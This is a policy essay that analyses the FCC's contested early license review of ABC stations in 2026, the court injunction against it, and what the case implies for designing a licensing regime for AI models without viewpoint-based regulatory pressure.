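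In July ABC chose not to broadcast a presidential address live. During the speech, Trump called for the network to lose its licences, and Carr said the following week that the FCC would weigh the decision in the renewal review. ABC sued in August. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, in Washington, blocked the review while the case continues, writing, "This is not a close case" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She also refused to dismiss the suit (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). The FCC said the injunction was wrong on the facts and the law and that it expected to win. As of the start of December 2026, ABC still holds all eight licences, and the FCC has made no finding against any programme.

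### How pressure works without a ruling

A station owner needs the FCC's consent to renew a licence, sell a station, or complete a merger in which licences change hands. In each case the agency can approve, refuse, attach conditions or delay. Nexstar was seeking approval to buy a rival, TEGNA, when it dropped Kimmel. It had an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel with the FCC, though its managers may have dropped him because they disliked the monologue. The agency approved the purchase, but a federal court in California halted it in April 2026. In the FCC's *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026), Gomez complained that clearance, approval and closing had all come on one day to avoid judicial review.

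The size of the possible loss does most of the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a station is worth $500 million and that annoying the regulator adds one percentage point to the chance of losing its licence. The expected cost is

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million,

about 15 times the $325,000 that Congress set in 2006 as the maximum fine for one indecent broadcast. And the FCC can fine a station only for breaking a rule, whereas a worry about renewal attaches to any broadcast that an official might dislike. AliKhan reasoned in much the same way. She held that early renewal proceedings "create a risk sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026).

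ABC gave the court some examples. In February 2026 the FCC began asking whether ABC's talk show "The View" owed equal airtime to the rivals of a Senate candidate it had interviewed. No political candidate appeared on the show between then and August, and ABC said it had passed over several because of the pressure. It also streamed the July address online, which it would not ordinarily have done. This is one party's evidence, and the FCC's lawyers dismissed the effects on speech as minimal and "self-inflicted". The FCC did not order any of these changes. But a company that censors itself to protect a licence does what a threat would be meant to achieve, and a judge then has no order to strike down.

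Leaving a case open can serve the same purpose as deciding it. In January 2025 the FCC's enforcement staff dismissed a complaint about ABC's handling of a presidential debate. The FCC under Carr reinstated it six days later, and it was still pending in August 2026. By then, the discrimination inquiry had produced more than 600 requests and 12,900 pages of documents. Gomez said of the debate complaint that "the process is the punishment", and this also applies to the discrimination inquiry.

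### Scarce airwaves and public trustees

The FCC's defence starts from the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. Two stations on the same frequency in the same city drown each other out, so somebody has to decide who may transmit. The government gives licensees free, exclusive use of a finite public resource, and Congress requires them to operate in the public interest in return. The FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) therefore describes a licence as a public trust. The Supreme Court accepted the core of this reasoning in the Red Lion case of 1969, when it upheld a rule requiring a radio station to offer reply time to a writer attacked on its air. The Court reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to a frequency that others must do without, and that listeners' interests come before the broadcaster's.

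The economist Ronald Coase had objected in 1959 that almost everything is scarce, including land and newsprint. Scarce things normally go to whoever pays for them, and the need to prevent interference is no reason for officials to judge what the buyer says. Cable and the internet have since weakened the scarcity argument further, because a viewer who dislikes ABC has thousands of alternatives. In 1987 the FCC abolished the fairness doctrine, the wider rule on balance, as unconstitutional.

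ABC's case depended less on scarcity than on whether the agency had retaliated against its speech. A court can accept that broadcasters are trustees and still forbid the agency to punish them for their opinions, because section 326 bars censorship and the First Amendment bars retaliation. To win, ABC had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the agency's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech caused the response. Only the last of these was seriously hard to prove.

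The FCC had a respectable argument that the April joke did not cause it to call in ABC's licences. Its inquiry into Disney's hiring began in March 2025, more than a year before the joke. It considered the answer Disney sent on 21 April 2026 deficient, and ordered the licences in a week later. It also stressed that a licence stays in force until every hearing and appeal is over, so ABC could operate as usual. But by the agency's own account, staff did not send Disney their eleven-page explanation of what was missing until 15 May, 17 days after the order. If the aim was to obtain documents, an explanation would normally come first. AliKhan found it "no coincidence" that the order came the day after the president's attack.

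Criticism has come from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called Carr's comments to the network "dangerous as hell", and former FCC chairs appointed by both parties described the review as a pretext, according to NOTUS's *ABC Fires Back at FCC Over 'Attempted Censorship'*. Szóka and Cohn (2026) argued in *Opposition of TechFreedom to Petitions to Deny* that the Constitution forbids retaliation even when the government's stated goal is balance, accuracy or fairness. Their point matters beyond television because officials who pressure a speaker nearly always describe their aim in such terms.

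### Proposals to license AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Microsoft proposed that month that the most capable models should need a licence and run only in licensed data centres. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the subcommittee, published a framework under which an independent body would license makers of advanced general-purpose models. A licence would depend on risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting.

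Four other senators, led by Mitt Romney, proposed a much narrower plan in April 2024. A developer would need a licence before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but the licensing evaluation would consider only whether the model had adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. None of these plans has become law. A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closest to an approval scheme. Makers of the largest models would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress doesn't pass it.

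Critics have mainly objected that licences protect the companies that already have them. A company like Microsoft could easily afford a rule that costs $20 million to satisfy, but the same rule would probably put a small rival out of business. Altman's support for licensing made some people suspicious for that reason.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, argued in 2023 that the duties in a licence matter more than the licence. The ABC affair supports his argument, though perhaps not in the way he intended. The FCC's useful rules, such as those on tower lights, are specific enough that a station knows whether it has complied. ABC's trouble came from the vaguest duty, to serve the public interest, combined with the FCC's power to put a station out of business. If Wheeler is right, a legislature may also be able to write the duties into an ordinary statute without requiring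 a licence, as Britain did in the Online Safety Act.

### What carries over

The scarcity of broadcast frequencies, used to justify licensing stations, has no close equivalent in AI. One company's chatbot does not interfere with another's, and providers buy their own computers. Chips are expensive and often in short supply, but the government does not give them away as it does frequencies. A licence for AI would need a different justification, and the plausible one is danger, which is why governments license nuclear plants and approve medicines. Danger would justify narrower powers than public trusteeship does. The risk that a model could help someone make a nerve agent would not entitle a regulator to supervise what the model says about the president.

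The threat of losing a licence carries over from broadcasting to AI, and it is the best argument for licensing. Without a licence, a regulator who finds a dangerous model must usually sue or prosecute, and the company may keep the model running for years in the meantime. A licensing body could suspend the model in a day. It could also switch off one capability or renew the licence for a shorter term, as the FCC may do with stations. These milder sanctions matter because a regulator will hardly ever use one that closes the company, and the threat of closure is mostly useful for putting pressure on the company in private.

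An AI licence could give a regulator more power than a broadcast licence does. ABC's licences come up for renewal once every eight years. An AI provider that needed approval for each new model and released one every three months would face 32 approvals in the same period. ABC's stations also stay on the air while they wait for renewal, whereas an unapproved model earns nothing, so a regulator could punish its maker just by delaying approval. China's filing system already gives officials this kind of power over chatbot companies.

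American broadcasting already had the obvious safeguards, and each had a gap.

| Safeguard | What protected ABC on paper | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Early renewal only when "essential" to an investigation | The agency decided for itself what was essential |
| Bar on censorship | Section 326 | The order cited discrimination and no programme |
| Fixed timetable | Eight-year licence terms | The early-renewal rule overrode it |
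| Court review | A lawsuit | The injunction came 211 days after the order |

Published rules for AI would therefore need to be a closed list of dangers, like Romney's four, with no general public interest clause. A good check on any proposed condition is whether two testers who vote for different parties would reach the same result. They would agree on whether a model gives working instructions for a listed pathogen, but not on whether it is unbiased. An executive order of July 2025 already requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A government may choose what it buys, but putting the same principles in a licence would put every provider in ABC's position.

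A bar on viewpoint conditions needs a way to deal with pretexts, since no regulator will admit to using one. If an official publicly attacks a company's output, the law could require the agency to show, from records made before the attack, that it would have taken the same step anyway. Carr's FCC could have produced a year of letters about hiring, but little to explain why it needed eight licences on 28 April. The law could also require agencies to publish their contacts with the White House about any licence holder.

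Court review has to come early. The FCC argued that only an appeals court could hear ABC's complaint, and only after a final order, which might have been years away. Even AliKhan refused to forbid informal threats, because ABC had not specified what they might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). A scheme for approving AI models could set a deadline, after which the regulator would have to persuade a judge that it needs more time. Automatic approval at the deadline would be simpler, but it is a bad idea for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

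An AI company would also start from a weaker legal position than ABC. A network's programmes are protected speech, but in 2025 the judge in the Garcia case was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's answers are. A provider punished for its model's output about a politician might therefore fail the first step of the test that ABC passed, which is to show that the speech is protected. The licensing statute itself would have to protect providers from such punishment.

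With limits this tight, a regulator could not use a licence to control slurs, swearing or sexual replies, which are most of what broadcast standards cover. That seems acceptable, because a rude answer can at worst offend somebody, and a regulator who could close a company over one would soon face demands to remove other answers.
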